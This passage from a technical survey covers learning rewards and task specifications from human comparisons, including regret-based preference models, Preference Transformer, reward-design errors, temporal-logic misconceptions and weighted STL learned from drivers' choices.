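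These studies show that people don't simply add up their feelings from each moment, but not that they track the kind of history the bell task needs. If each room gives the observer a fixed feeling, a direct run that ends in the more pleasant room gets the higher peak–end score whichever bell rang. A peak–end judge with fixed feelings therefore fails the bell task for the same reason a per-step reward does. To judge the runs correctly, the person must feel differently about room A depending on which bell rang.

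### Summed reward or regret

Machine learning researchers have asked a narrower question: when people compare short segments, do they compare the rewards collected or the quality of the decisions? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. For one step, it is

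regret(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a),

where V\*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. The model then uses the same logistic curve as Bradley–Terry, with negative regret as the score.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal, and a person compares two segments of two steps each. In one the robot walks toward the goal, and in the other it walks away. Both have a summed reward of −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts a 50–50 split. Each step toward the goal has a regret of 0. Each step away has a regret of 2, because the robot loses a step and must also walk back. The segments' regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and a model based on regret predicts a 98% chance that the person prefers the robot walking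 toward the goal.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Players earned 50 dollars for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with a small cost for each move and a small gain for coins. Participants practised driving the van, then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 judgments from 50 participants.

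The regret model predicted these judgments better. Its average penalty on judgments held back for testing was 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These penalties correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the person's answer, so the improvement is modest. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more from its first state to its last (a rank correlation of at least 0.3).

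They then learned rewards from the judgments and computed the best policy for each. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 judgments or more, but the regret model did so more often with about 90 or fewer. Knox and colleagues had even collected some of the data solely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without that data.

Regret can also distinguish between rewards that sums cannot. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes the totals of two equally long segments by the same amount, so comparisons of summed reward cannot reveal the constant. In the goal-reaching example, changing −1 per step to +1 would make the robot avoid the goal forever, but the judgments predicted from summed reward would stay the same. Regret would change because the best action would change. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons generated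 by regret always identify a reward with the right optimal policies, which summed reward does not guarantee.

None of this requires the person to remember anything, because a step's regret, like a per-step reward, depends only on the current state and action. The regret of entering room A from the corridor is therefore the same after either call, so the regret model fails on the bell task just as summed reward does. The delivery study couldn't have revealed a preference that depends on history, since the researchers gave participants a per-step reward and asked them to judge by it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program models their judgments using summed reward. What the program learns for each step is then closer to the negative of that step's regret than to a reward, but it still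 depends only on the current state and action.

The distinction also largely disappears for complete runs. If two runs start in the same state, involve no chance events, and end where no more reward is possible, each run's regret is the best achievable return minus its own return, so the two models make identical predictions. Knox and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about short segments, where the final state helps predict what would happen next.

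The way people judge segments can also change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people toward one model or the other in a similar delivery game. Their first experiment split 124 people into three groups. One group saw each segment's summed reward on the screen, another saw its regret, and the third was the control. Nobody told the first two groups to use these numbers, but each group's judgments fitted the quantity it saw significantly better than the control group's did.

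In practice nobody knows the true reward in advance, so the researchers also trained people to apply one of the two models. This worked when people judged the same game they had trained on. When they moved on to a different game, only those trained on summed reward kept applying the model they had learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to work out. Changing only the wording of the question also had significant effects for some models and settings. A reward model can therefore fit a set of comparisons poorly because of the interface as well as the objective.

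### What corrections reveal about timing

A 2026 study of people correcting a robot arm might seem to count against judging whole trajectories. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a seven-jointed arm as it picked up and placed objects. The study compares four ways of turning each correction into preferences:

- Trajectory: the corrected path as a whole is better than the path the robot would have taken from that point.
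- Timestep: the corrected path is better than the planned one at each of 30 matched points.
- Decreasing: the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in.
- Peak-and-drop: it improved up to some moment and then got worse, an idea inspired by the peak–end rule.

A small neural network learned from these preferences to assign a value to each moment, and the researchers tested the learned values in two ways. In the first test, goal inference, they used the values to identify the true target among about 2,500 positions in the workspace. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the inferred distribution over positions matches one centered on the true target. In the second test, correction forecasting, a recurrent network took the last 100 learned values, covering ten seconds, and predicted how soon the person would intervene.

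| Preferences used | Goal-inference error | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| Timestep | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| Decreasing | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| Peak-and-drop | 0.239 | 1.109 |

These figures come from the stage when the researchers were choosing their settings. In the final comparison, they added two models, one combining Timestep with Decreasing and one adapted from earlier work on interventions. Trajectory was again the worst of the six at goal inference, and its results varied widely between training runs. The combined model had the lowest goal-inference error, but its lead over Timestep and Decreasing was not statistically significant.

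The Trajectory method compares the part of the path after the person intervened with a path the robot never carried out, rather than comparing two complete runs. It scores each path by averaging its moment-by-moment values, so it is close to a per-step model and has no learned memory, though a few hand-designed features summarize the path so far, including one for how clearly the motion reveals the robot's goal. The Timestep method also gets 30 comparisons from each correction, while Trajectory gets one. Timestep's advantage may come from this extra detail about where the two paths differ, so it doesn't show that people judge one moment at a time.

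In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled the order of the past values, and forecasts got significantly worse for five of the six models. So when people step in depends on how the run has been going, or at least on which values are most recent. Peak-and-drop did worse than Decreasing on both tests, which doesn't support the idea that values peak shortly before an intervention. That idea is different from the peak–end rule, which is about how people rate an experience after it is over.

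### A recurrent network that remembers

If a judgment does depend on history, a program can try to learn the relevant memory together with the reward. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, assume that the score of a trajectory is

G = R(s₀, a₀, h₁) + R(s₁, a₁, h₂) + …, where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

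The hidden state h is a running summary of the past. The program must learn h's initial value, how to update it (δ), and how it affects reward (R). In the bell task, a suitable h records the call, retains it through the corridor and tracks whether the robot is in the right room. h plays the same role as the automaton's state in a product state, except that h is learned instead of being specified in advance.

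Early and colleagues noticed that this matches an existing problem called multiple instance learning, in which a program learns from labels for bags of items but not for the individual items. Here the bag is a trajectory, the items are its steps, and the label is the trajectory's total reward. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and labelled totals.

Three of their models use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that updates a vector of numbers at each step. The first predicts a total from the final vector. Its reward for a single step is the predicted total after that step minus the predicted total before it, much like Bowling and colleagues' history-dependent reward. The second predicts a reward at every step and adds them up, so training acts on the rewards directly. The third also passes the current state and action directly to the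 part of the network that outputs the reward, so the vector can be used to store the past. A fourth model, a network without memory, serves as the per-step baseline.

The researchers tested these models on five simulated tasks. In the one most like the bell task, an agent must collect a key before a treasure zone gives any reward, and the state contains only the agent's position. The per-step baseline had a mean squared error of 7.76 when predicting total reward. The three memory models had errors of 0.36, 0.49 and 0.39, in the order above. However, the first model predicted the rewards of individual steps much less accurately than the other two, which matters because a learning agent uses those rewards.

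Early and colleagues trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the hidden vector as well as the ordinary state. In the hardest task, a spacecraft had to spend 50 time steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover. Only the agents using the third model reliably learned to hover, and they did better than agents given the true reward and the true hidden state. The researchers suggest the learned version may have been easier to exploit. Agents given the true reward but no hidden state did poorly, as a robot in the corridor would if it didn't know which bell had rung.

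All the labels came from a program that computed the exact total reward. In one test, the researchers randomly swapped labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, the third model did better than the baseline did with clean labels until at least 30% of the third model's labels were swapped. But random swaps are a weak substitute for human error, because a person who gives extra weight to endings errs in the same direction every time.

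### Weighting moments by attention

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained on actual human comparisons. Their model gives a segment of H steps the score

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H,

and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between two scores. The reward rₜ can depend on everything in the segment up to step t. The weight wₜ can depend on the whole segment, including what comes later. A per-step model is the special case in which each reward ignores the past and all the weights are equal.

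Transformers are neural networks built on attention, which calculates how much each element of a sequence contributes to an output. The model uses attention in two stages. For each step, the first stage uses only that step and earlier ones to produce a vector summarizing the segment so far. The second stage turns each vector into a reward and two further vectors, a query and a key. Comparing one step's query with every step's key produces a set of attention weights that add up to 1. Averaging these sets over all the queries gives the weights wₜ. Training uses the same penalty for each judgment as Christiano and colleagues' method and treats ties the same way.

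Because the weights wₜ also add up to 1, the score is a weighted average and doesn't grow just because a segment is longer. Giving half the weight to the worst moment and half to the last would reproduce the peak–end calculation for the cold-water trials. For the bell task, the reward could be 1 in the room that called and 0 elsewhere, with nearly all the weight on the last step.

Kim and colleagues labelled 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task themselves, usually in ten minutes or less. They then trained agents on fixed sets of recorded behaviour, using rewards from three models: a per-step network, an LSTM based on Early and colleagues' design, and the Preference Transformer. The table gives average scores for each group of tasks. Scores for the robot arm are the percentage of successful attempts, and the rest are relative to expert performance.

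| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Per-step model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot arm | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

The Preference Transformer's advantage is largest in the mazes, but it doesn't hold for every task. On one of the four arm tasks, the per-step model succeeded 91% of the time and the Preference Transformer 87%. The LSTM has memory too, but it beat the per-step model only slightly in the mazes and did worse with the arm, so memory alone doesn't explain the Preference Transformer's gains. They may come from the weights, the transformer's way of processing sequences, or both.

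The researchers repeated the experiments with a scripted labeller that always preferred the segment with the higher summed benchmark reward. It often disagreed with the human labellers. In one maze example, the people considered which way the robot was heading, but the scripted labeller did not. The per-step model and the LSTM did considerably worse with human labels than with scripted ones, while the Preference Transformer did well with both. Tests that use only scripted labels can therefore overstate how well a per-step model would do with human labels.

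The disagreement shows that people weren't adding up the benchmark's reward, but a different per-step reward, perhaps one that takes the robot's heading into account, might still fit their comparisons. The Preference Transformer also succeeded with scripted labels, which came from a plain sum of per-step rewards, so its gains there can't come from capturing human memory. Kim and colleagues expect that a model with access to the past produces rewards that are easier to learn from.

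Their clearest case of history dependence is a one-legged robot that they trained to do double backflips using 300 comparisons. The robot's current position doesn't show how many rotations it has completed, and an agent trained with a per-step reward failed to learn the trick.

An agent trained on the model also misses part of what the model learned, because it receives the reward rₜ at each step without the weight wₜ. In the bell example, a robot with the trace "a, a, b" would keep the reward it collected while briefly in the right room, even though the weighted score of the whole run is close to zero. The reward model's input covers only the last H steps, so it can exclude an early call. In the main experiments, the agents chose actions from the current state alone, so a robot in the corridor would have to guess even if its rewards were correct. Early and colleagues avoid this last problem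 by giving the agent the hidden vector.

Memory has not become standard in reward models since then. *Rewarding DINO*, from 2026, still predicts reward from the current camera images. The corrections study from the same year uses a recurrent network only to forecast interventions, and each of its learned values is based on a single moment.

### Neural memory compared with an automaton

The main advantage of these neural models is that nobody has to specify in advance which events matter. Before an automaton can count backflips, somebody has to define when a rotation is complete and write a labelling function that detects it. Kim and colleagues needed only recordings of the robot and people's judgments of them.

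The result is harder to interpret, however. Early and colleagues limited their hidden vector to two numbers so that they could plot it, and in the key task the points before and after collecting the key formed separate groups. They could see this because they knew the true task and colored the points accordingly, which an engineer couldn't do with an unknown task. Kim and colleagues' weights rise sharply when the robot turns toward the goal or flips over, which shows when something important happened but not what rule the person was applying.

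A flexible model can also learn the person's habits of judgment as if they were part of the task. Early and colleagues explicitly allow the hidden state to represent either something in the environment that the state leaves out or something in the mind of the person judging, and comparisons are consistent with both. If people favor the longer cold-water trial because it ends better, a model that fits their choices well will reward a robot for adding a mildly unpleasant ending to an unpleasant procedure. Doctors face a similar choice with patients, and *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* examines its ethics.

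Good performance on short runs also doesn't guarantee good performance on long ones. The five-state bell automaton stores the call exactly, however many rooms the robot visits. A neural network stores it as numbers that change at every step, and small errors can build up. To illustrate roughly, suppose each visit has a 1% chance of flipping the remembered call. The memory is then right about 91% of the time after ten visits but only 57% of the time after a hundred. Real networks don't fail this randomly, but low error within a 100-step limit, as in most of Early and colleagues' tasks, doesn't establish that error stays low on longer runs. They also checked their models with hand-made test trajectories, which can expose mistakes only on the runs someone thinks to try. An engineer can check every state and transition of an automaton, which covers traces of any length.

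## What changes when comparisons replace a hand-written reward or formula?

A person who wants a robot to visit A and then B can assign a reward to each room, write a formula, or compare runs. These methods require different input from the person, and mistakes become apparent in different ways.

| | Numeric reward | Formula | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person supplies | A number for each state or event | A statement in temporal logic | Judgments on pairs of runs |
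| What the method assumes | The run with the highest total is the one the person wants | The formula means what its author thinks it means | The judgments reflect the task, and the learner can represent it |
| How an error appears | The trained robot does something odd | The robot obeys the formula but does the wrong thing, or a check fails | The learned model and the person disagree about a new pair |
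| How to correct it | Change the numbers and retrain | Rewrite the formula | Add judgments, or use a richer model |

### A reward that produces a loop

Suppose a designer assigns 1 to a visit to A and 2 to a visit to B, because B completes the task. Visits are four steps apart and the discount factor is 0.95 per step, so each visit counts for 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815 as much as the one before. A robot that visits A, then B, and stops earns 1 + 0.815 × 2 ≈ 2.63. A robot that visits B forever earns

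2 + 2(0.815) + 2(0.815)² + … = 2 / (1 − 0.815) ≈ 10.8.

The designer may not notice the fault until the trained robot keeps returning to B. One comparison would expose it before training. The person prefers "a, b" to "b, b", but the reward is 2.63 for "a, b" and 3.63 for "b, b". Comparing "a, b" with "b, a" exposes a second fault, because the reward for the wrong order is also higher, at 2.81.

These comparisons show that the reward is wrong, but not how to repair it. Changing the numbers won't help, because the earlier proof holds for any pair of numbers. Ending the run at the first visit to B would prevent looping there, but the robot could still loop at A. After visiting A, it is back in the corridor with the same choice as before, so if going to A first was worthwhile once, it is worthwhile every time. With the original numbers, visiting A forever earns about 5.39.

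A reward machine can solve the problem by giving 1 for the first visit to A, 2 for the first visit to B after that, and 0 otherwise. The run "a, b" then earns 2.63, and no other run earns more. Choosing the numbers can still take work in larger tasks. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, note that even with a formal specification, the values often need calibration to prevent unintended behaviour. They avoid this calibration by ranking runs with an automaton and learning a reward from the rankings.

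### How practitioners design rewards

Experienced people make similar mistakes even when a correct per-step reward exists. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning to train an agent in a small grid world. Food was in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal was to maximize the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent wasn't hungry.

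Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, which depended on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards made the intended behaviour optimal. Only 47% still did when food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% of participants had failed to encode the task.

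Booth and colleagues attribute most of these failures to how participants thought about reward. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions by how good each one was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and 1 to being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to drink water forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable. The agent earns 0.3 per step at the water, but if it leaves to find food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step until it gets back. Another participant described this problem aloud but still submitted a reward that causes it when the food and water are far apart.

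The study covers only one artificial task, but trial and error is common elsewhere. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it to design their most recent reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found trial and error in all eight driving publications whose authors described their process. Those authors typically adjusted the reward until the learning algorithm produced a satisfactory policy, which can make the reward overly specific to that algorithm. Of the 22 participants in the grid-world study who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm.

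Comparisons can help check a reward without replacing it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between rewards for a version of the same food-and-water task. They had a simulated expert's ranking of 12 runs, and the study tested whether measuring how well each reward agreed with such rankings would help them choose. Twelve ranked runs provide 66 pairs, and a pair in which the agent drinks constantly in one run and eats regularly in the other would expose the faulty reward above.

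### Three formulas for the same sentence

A formula avoids the looping problem because a robot gains nothing by satisfying it twice. The difficulty is writing the right one. Here are three plausible versions of "visit A, then B", and whether each accepts three possible runs:

| Formula | "a, b" | "b, a" | "b, a, b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually a, and eventually b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| eventually (a and next eventually b) | Yes | No | Yes |
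| (not b) until (a and next eventually b) | Yes | No | No |

The first formula allows the visits in any order. The second requires a visit to B after a visit to A, but permits an earlier visit to B. The third also rules out that earlier visit. The English sentence doesn't specify whether the person wants the second or the third.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how often people make such mistakes in ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes infinite traces. They tested 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had previously encountered LTL, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. When translating English sentences into formulas, the groups got 47%, 28% and 47% of answers wrong. All three groups did better at translating formulas into English, getting 23%, 15% and 24% wrong.

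When writing formulas, people most often made the mistake of omitting "always". For example, someone who writes "not c" for "never enter C" forbids C only at the first position. When reading them, many people forgot that "φ until ψ" requires ψ to happen eventually. They would think that a robot that never moves satisfies "(not b) until a", although the formula requires a visit to A. Half of the first student group and nine of the 11 later students made this kind of mistake. Some errors came from ambiguous English, such as "Blue will turn on", which can mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it must switch from off to on.

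Formulas are still hard to write correctly when traces are finite. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested two groups of British students, and 24 people recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics, on their understanding of LTLf. The two student groups made errors in 21% and 25% of the formulas they wrote, and the symposium group in 34%. One source of error is that "always next red" is false on every finite trace, because the last position has no next one.

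The same people were much better at deciding whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. The students got 2% to 3% of these answers wrong, and the symposium group got 8% wrong. This gives some indirect support to methods that ask people to judge examples instead of writing rules. It is indirect because participants checked traces against somebody else's formula, whereas a person comparing robot runs judges them by their own preferences.

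### Checking a formula that somebody else wrote

If a program writes the formula, a person still has to decide whether it is right. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) tested how well 62 people could do this, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with an STL specification for the blue team. For each one, they had to say whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, whether some such plans could lose, or whether no plan could obey it.

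Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average. Since half the specifications were valid, someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, and they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Translating the symbols into English or presenting the specification as a decision tree made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong.

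Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) followed up in *STL* by asking 55 people a simpler question with two possible answers. Average accuracy was 65%, against 50% for guessing. Some participants had to construct example runs before answering, with or without feedback on whether the runs obeyed the specification. These two groups took about twice as long as the control group, but their accuracy (66% and 67%) was not significantly better than the control group's 62%.

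Checking formulas matters more now that language models can write them. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given no examples, correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one case, it treated "unless" as a simple negation instead of "until a condition occurs". Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but someone still has to find the rest. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers two aids for people without training in logic: explanations that link each part of a formula to the original requirement, and timeline diagrams. Siu and colleagues' participants preferred the English version but did no better with it, which is a reason to test whether such aids improve accuracy.

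None of these studies had the same people express one task as a reward, a formula and a set of comparisons. The studies show that writing rewards and formulas is error-prone, but not that comparisons would have produced fewer errors overall.

### What comparisons cost

A formula can describe the whole task at once, while a choice between two runs carries at most one bit of information. Allowing four verdicts (better, worse, equal and incomparable) raises the maximum to two bits. Picking out one task from a million equally likely possibilities takes about 20 bits, or at least 20 two-way judgments or ten four-way ones, even if every answer is correct and every pair is perfectly chosen.

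Mistakes increase the number of comparisons needed. If a person answers correctly 95% of the time, each two-way comparison carries at most about 0.71 bits, and identifying the task reliably takes at least about 28 comparisons. At 73% accuracy, each carries at most about 0.16 bits, and the minimum rises to about 126. A comparison also doesn't show how much better one run is than the other, which matters when the robot must choose between risky plans.

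The person must also see enough of each run to judge it. If a run lasts a minute, watching both runs in each of 100 comparisons takes 200 minutes at normal speed. At the three to five seconds per judgment that Christiano and colleagues reported for short clips, 100 comparisons would take five to eight minutes. Showing the trace instead of a video saves time, but the person can't see anything the labels omit.

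Someone must still choose those labels if the learner works with formulas or automata. Roy and Huang, for example, fix the set of events before learning starts. If a person prefers one of two runs that have the same trace, further comparisons won't help until someone changes the labels.

### When to write the formula, and when to combine methods

If an expert already knows the rule and has a tool to check it, writing the formula is usually better. "Always not c" forbids every run that enters C, including runs nobody thought to show. Learning the same rule from comparisons requires examples in which C matters, and the learner may still miss an unusual way of entering it.

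A checking tool can find formulas that are impossible to satisfy or that conflict with one another. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for doing this with STL requirements. But this check doesn't show whether a consistent formula matches the person's intention. The formula "eventually a, and eventually b" passes even if the person cares about the order. Failed tests can also be hard to diagnose. *Computer Says No* (Wickström, 2025) describes how a user may get only the result "false", perhaps with a trace, and must work out which part of the formula caused it.

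Combining methods makes sense when the person knows part of the task. An expert can write the strict requirements as a formula and use comparisons to set the priorities among them. Alternatively, a person or language model can propose several formulas, and judgments of runs can be used to choose between them. For the three formulas above, asking whether "b, a" is as good as "a, b" tests whether order matters. If order matters, asking whether "b, a, b" is as good as "a, b" distinguishes the second formula from the third. Roy and Huang describe a similar earlier system by Gavran and colleagues, which starts from a plain-language description and one example trace.

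Siu and colleagues likewise suggest offering several specifications and asking which is valid, to counter people's tendency to approve whatever they are shown. They also suggest displaying example runs, but the follow-up experiment indicates that the choice of examples matters. When a specification allowed losing runs, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have produced example runs that obeyed it. A run can obey a specification without revealing that the specification also allows losing runs. Hurley and colleagues therefore propose that a program should find the awkward examples, such as varied runs that only just satisfy the formula and so have a robustness close to zero. A person could then reject an unwanted run without imagining it first.

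## If the task formula is known, how can comparisons set its priorities?

The hospital robot must end in the room the call came from, arrive within thirty seconds and keep half a metre from the walls. Weighted STL keeps these requirements fixed and uses comparisons only to set the weights, which determine how the runs that meet the requirements are ranked.

### How weights change a ranking

Weighted STL puts a positive weight on each part of an "and" or an "or", and on each time point of an "always" or an "eventually". The weighted robustness r then follows these rules:

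- For a basic inequality, r is the margin by which it holds, as in ordinary STL.
- r(not φ) = −r(φ).
- r(φ and ψ) = min(w₁ r(φ), w₂ r(ψ)).
- r(φ or ψ) = max(w₁ r(φ), w₂ r(ψ)).
- For "always φ", r is the smallest value of wₜ r(φ at time t) over the time points in the interval.
- For "eventually φ", r is the largest such value.

"Until" combines a maximum and a minimum in the same way. If every weight is 1, the result is ordinary robustness.

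Suppose two runs both end in the right room, so only clearance and arrival time matter. The careful run stays 0.9 metres from the walls and takes 28 seconds, so its margins are 0.4 metres and 2 seconds. The quick run stays 0.6 metres from the walls and takes 20 seconds, so its margins are 0.1 metres and 10 seconds.

| Weight on clearance | Weight on time | Careful run | Quick run | Higher score |
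|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | min(0.4, 2) = 0.4 | min(0.1, 10) = 0.1 | Careful |
| 1 | 0.04 | min(0.4, 0.08) = 0.08 | min(0.1, 0.4) = 0.1 | Quick |

With the clearance weight at 1, the order reverses when the time weight falls below 0.05. The score is the minimum of the weighted margins, so shrinking the time margins makes them more likely to determine it. This is why a smaller time weight favors the quicker run. The weights also convert between units, since unweighted robustness compares metres directly with seconds.

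Weights on time points can express a preference for doing something sooner. An unweighted "eventually" gives the same score to a robot that gets one metre inside the room at second 5 and one that gets there only at second 25. With a weight of 0.9ᵗ at second t, the scores are 0.59 and 0.07.

### Why no rater can make a violation win

A reckless run that takes 15 seconds but passes 0.45 metres from a wall has margins of −0.05 and 15, so its score is min(−0.05w₁, 15w₂). For any positive weights, this score is negative, while the scores of the careful and quick runs are positive.

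The general proof works upward from the smallest parts of the formula. Basic inequalities have no weights, so their robustness has the same sign as in ordinary STL. Suppose the same is true of all the parts that an operator combines. Multiplying their robustness values by positive weights doesn't change the signs. A minimum is positive exactly when all its values are, and negative exactly when at least one is. A maximum is positive exactly when at least one of its values is, and negative exactly when all are. So the sign of the combination depends only on the signs of the parts, and the weights can't change it. "Not" reverses the sign with or without weights. Repeating this argument at each level covers the whole formula.

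A run that violates the formula therefore never outranks one that satisfies it, even if the rater prefers it. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rolling stop at a stop sign, which some drivers prefer although it is illegal. No weights can fit a comparison that favors the rolling stop over a full stop. The method looks for weights that fit as many comparisons as possible, so it treats this one as an unavoidable error.

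The same property limits what the program can learn. Perhaps the half-metre rule was an engineer's guess, and 40 centimetres would be safe. Hospital staff might repeatedly choose the reckless run, but the program would never relax the rule. An engineer would have to look through the comparisons that didn't fit and notice that they all involved the same requirement.

Rules that require equality cause a different problem. "The speed is zero" means that the speed v and −v are both at least 0, so its robustness is the smaller of v and −v, which is never above 0. Every car that makes a full stop scores exactly 0 on this rule, and multiplying 0 by a weight doesn't separate them. Karagulle and colleagues replace the speed condition with a signal that is +∞ when the car has stopped and −∞ otherwise. For cars that stop, the rule then doesn't affect the minimum, so other parts of the formula can rank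 them. A drawback is that a car that creeps past the sign and one that speeds past it both score −∞.

### Weights chosen by hand

*Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced weighted STL to express preferences through weights that people chose themselves. Weights on "and" and "always" set the importance of requirements that must all hold, while weights on "or" and "eventually" set priorities among alternatives, any one of which is enough.

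Their weighting rule differs from the one above. It first divides each weight by the total to get each part's share. In an "and", it then multiplies a part's score by one minus its share if the part is satisfied, and by its share if the part is violated. In one of their examples, staying above a lower limit has a weight of 4 and staying below an upper limit has a weight of 2, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. The lower limit, which has the larger weight, determines the overall score whether both requirements are satisfied or both are violated. A signal that satisfies both by 0.25 scores min(0.083, 0.167) = 0.083, and one that violates both by 0.25 scores min(−0.167, −0.083) = −0.167.

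Later papers use the plain rule, which makes weights harder to interpret. With weights of 4 and 2, the satisfying signal scores min(1, 0.5) = 0.5, set by the requirement with the smaller weight, while the violating signal scores min(−1, −0.5) = −1, set by the one with the larger weight. In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues point out a similar reversal when a formula contains "not". They conclude that the size of a weight is not easy to interpret and that it is better to look at the order of the weighted robustness values.

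Weights can also rank violations, which is useful when no run can meet every requirement. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car that must reach a goal within seven steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked area in that lane, so it has to either drive through the blocked area or leave the lane. They score the two trajectories with a version of robustness that uses weighted averages. Each trajectory violates one rule by 0.25. If avoiding the blocked area has 0.5 of the weight and staying in the lane has 0.25, driving through the blocked area scores −0.125 and leaving the lane scores −0.0625, so the car should leave the lane.

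They also introduced a navigation task that later papers reuse. A robot starts near one corner of a 10-by-10 area and must visit region A or region B in the first half of the run, then region C in the second half. It must also stay inside the area and avoid an unsafe square in the middle. The layout is symmetrical, so only the weights favor A or B. When the researchers gave A twice the weight of B, the best trajectory went through A, and when they swapped the weights, it went through B. They left learning the weights to future work.

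### Learning the weights from drivers' choices

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues studied that problem in two simulated driving scenarios, in which a car approaches either a stop sign or a crosswalk that a pedestrian is crossing. For each scenario, they generated a hundred trajectories that obeyed the traffic rules and showed eight people 50 pairs of them.

Finding the best weights is difficult because a small change usually leaves the number of correctly ordered pairs the same, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust them. The researchers tried two solutions. One replaces the minimum, the maximum and the count with smooth approximations, then uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The other draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best. It can limit the search to weights between 0 and 1, since multiplying the outermost weights by the same positive number multiplies every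 score by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, the weights (25, 1) rank the hospital runs the same way as (1, 0.04).

For comparison, they trained a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Both used the unweighted robustness and a description of the car's motion in five frequency bands. The table shows the percentage of pairs each method ordered correctly, averaged over the eight people and ten random splits into 35 training pairs and 15 test pairs.

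| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Crosswalk, training | Crosswalk, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random sampling | 81.2 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Weighted STL, gradients | 80.2 | 72.4 | too slow | too slow |
| Bradley–Terry | 82.7 | 75.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Support vector machine | 78.9 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

Random sampling did about as well as the alternatives at the stop sign and slightly better at the crosswalk. Enforcing the traffic rules therefore didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, at least among lawful trajectories. Some of the errors at the stop sign probably came from participants' inconsistent answers. Participants answered those questions twice, and all the methods were less accurate for people whose answers were less consistent.

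The researchers then simulated 100 illegal trajectories at the stop sign and paired each with a lawful one. Using one participant's data, they trained the models only on pairs of lawful trajectories and checked how often each model preferred the lawful trajectory in the new pairs. Weighted STL preferred it every time, the Bradley–Terry model 40% of the time and the support vector machine 31%. When they added 50 of the new pairs to the training set and tested on the other 50, the Bradley–Terry model improved to 87% and the support vector machine to 100%.

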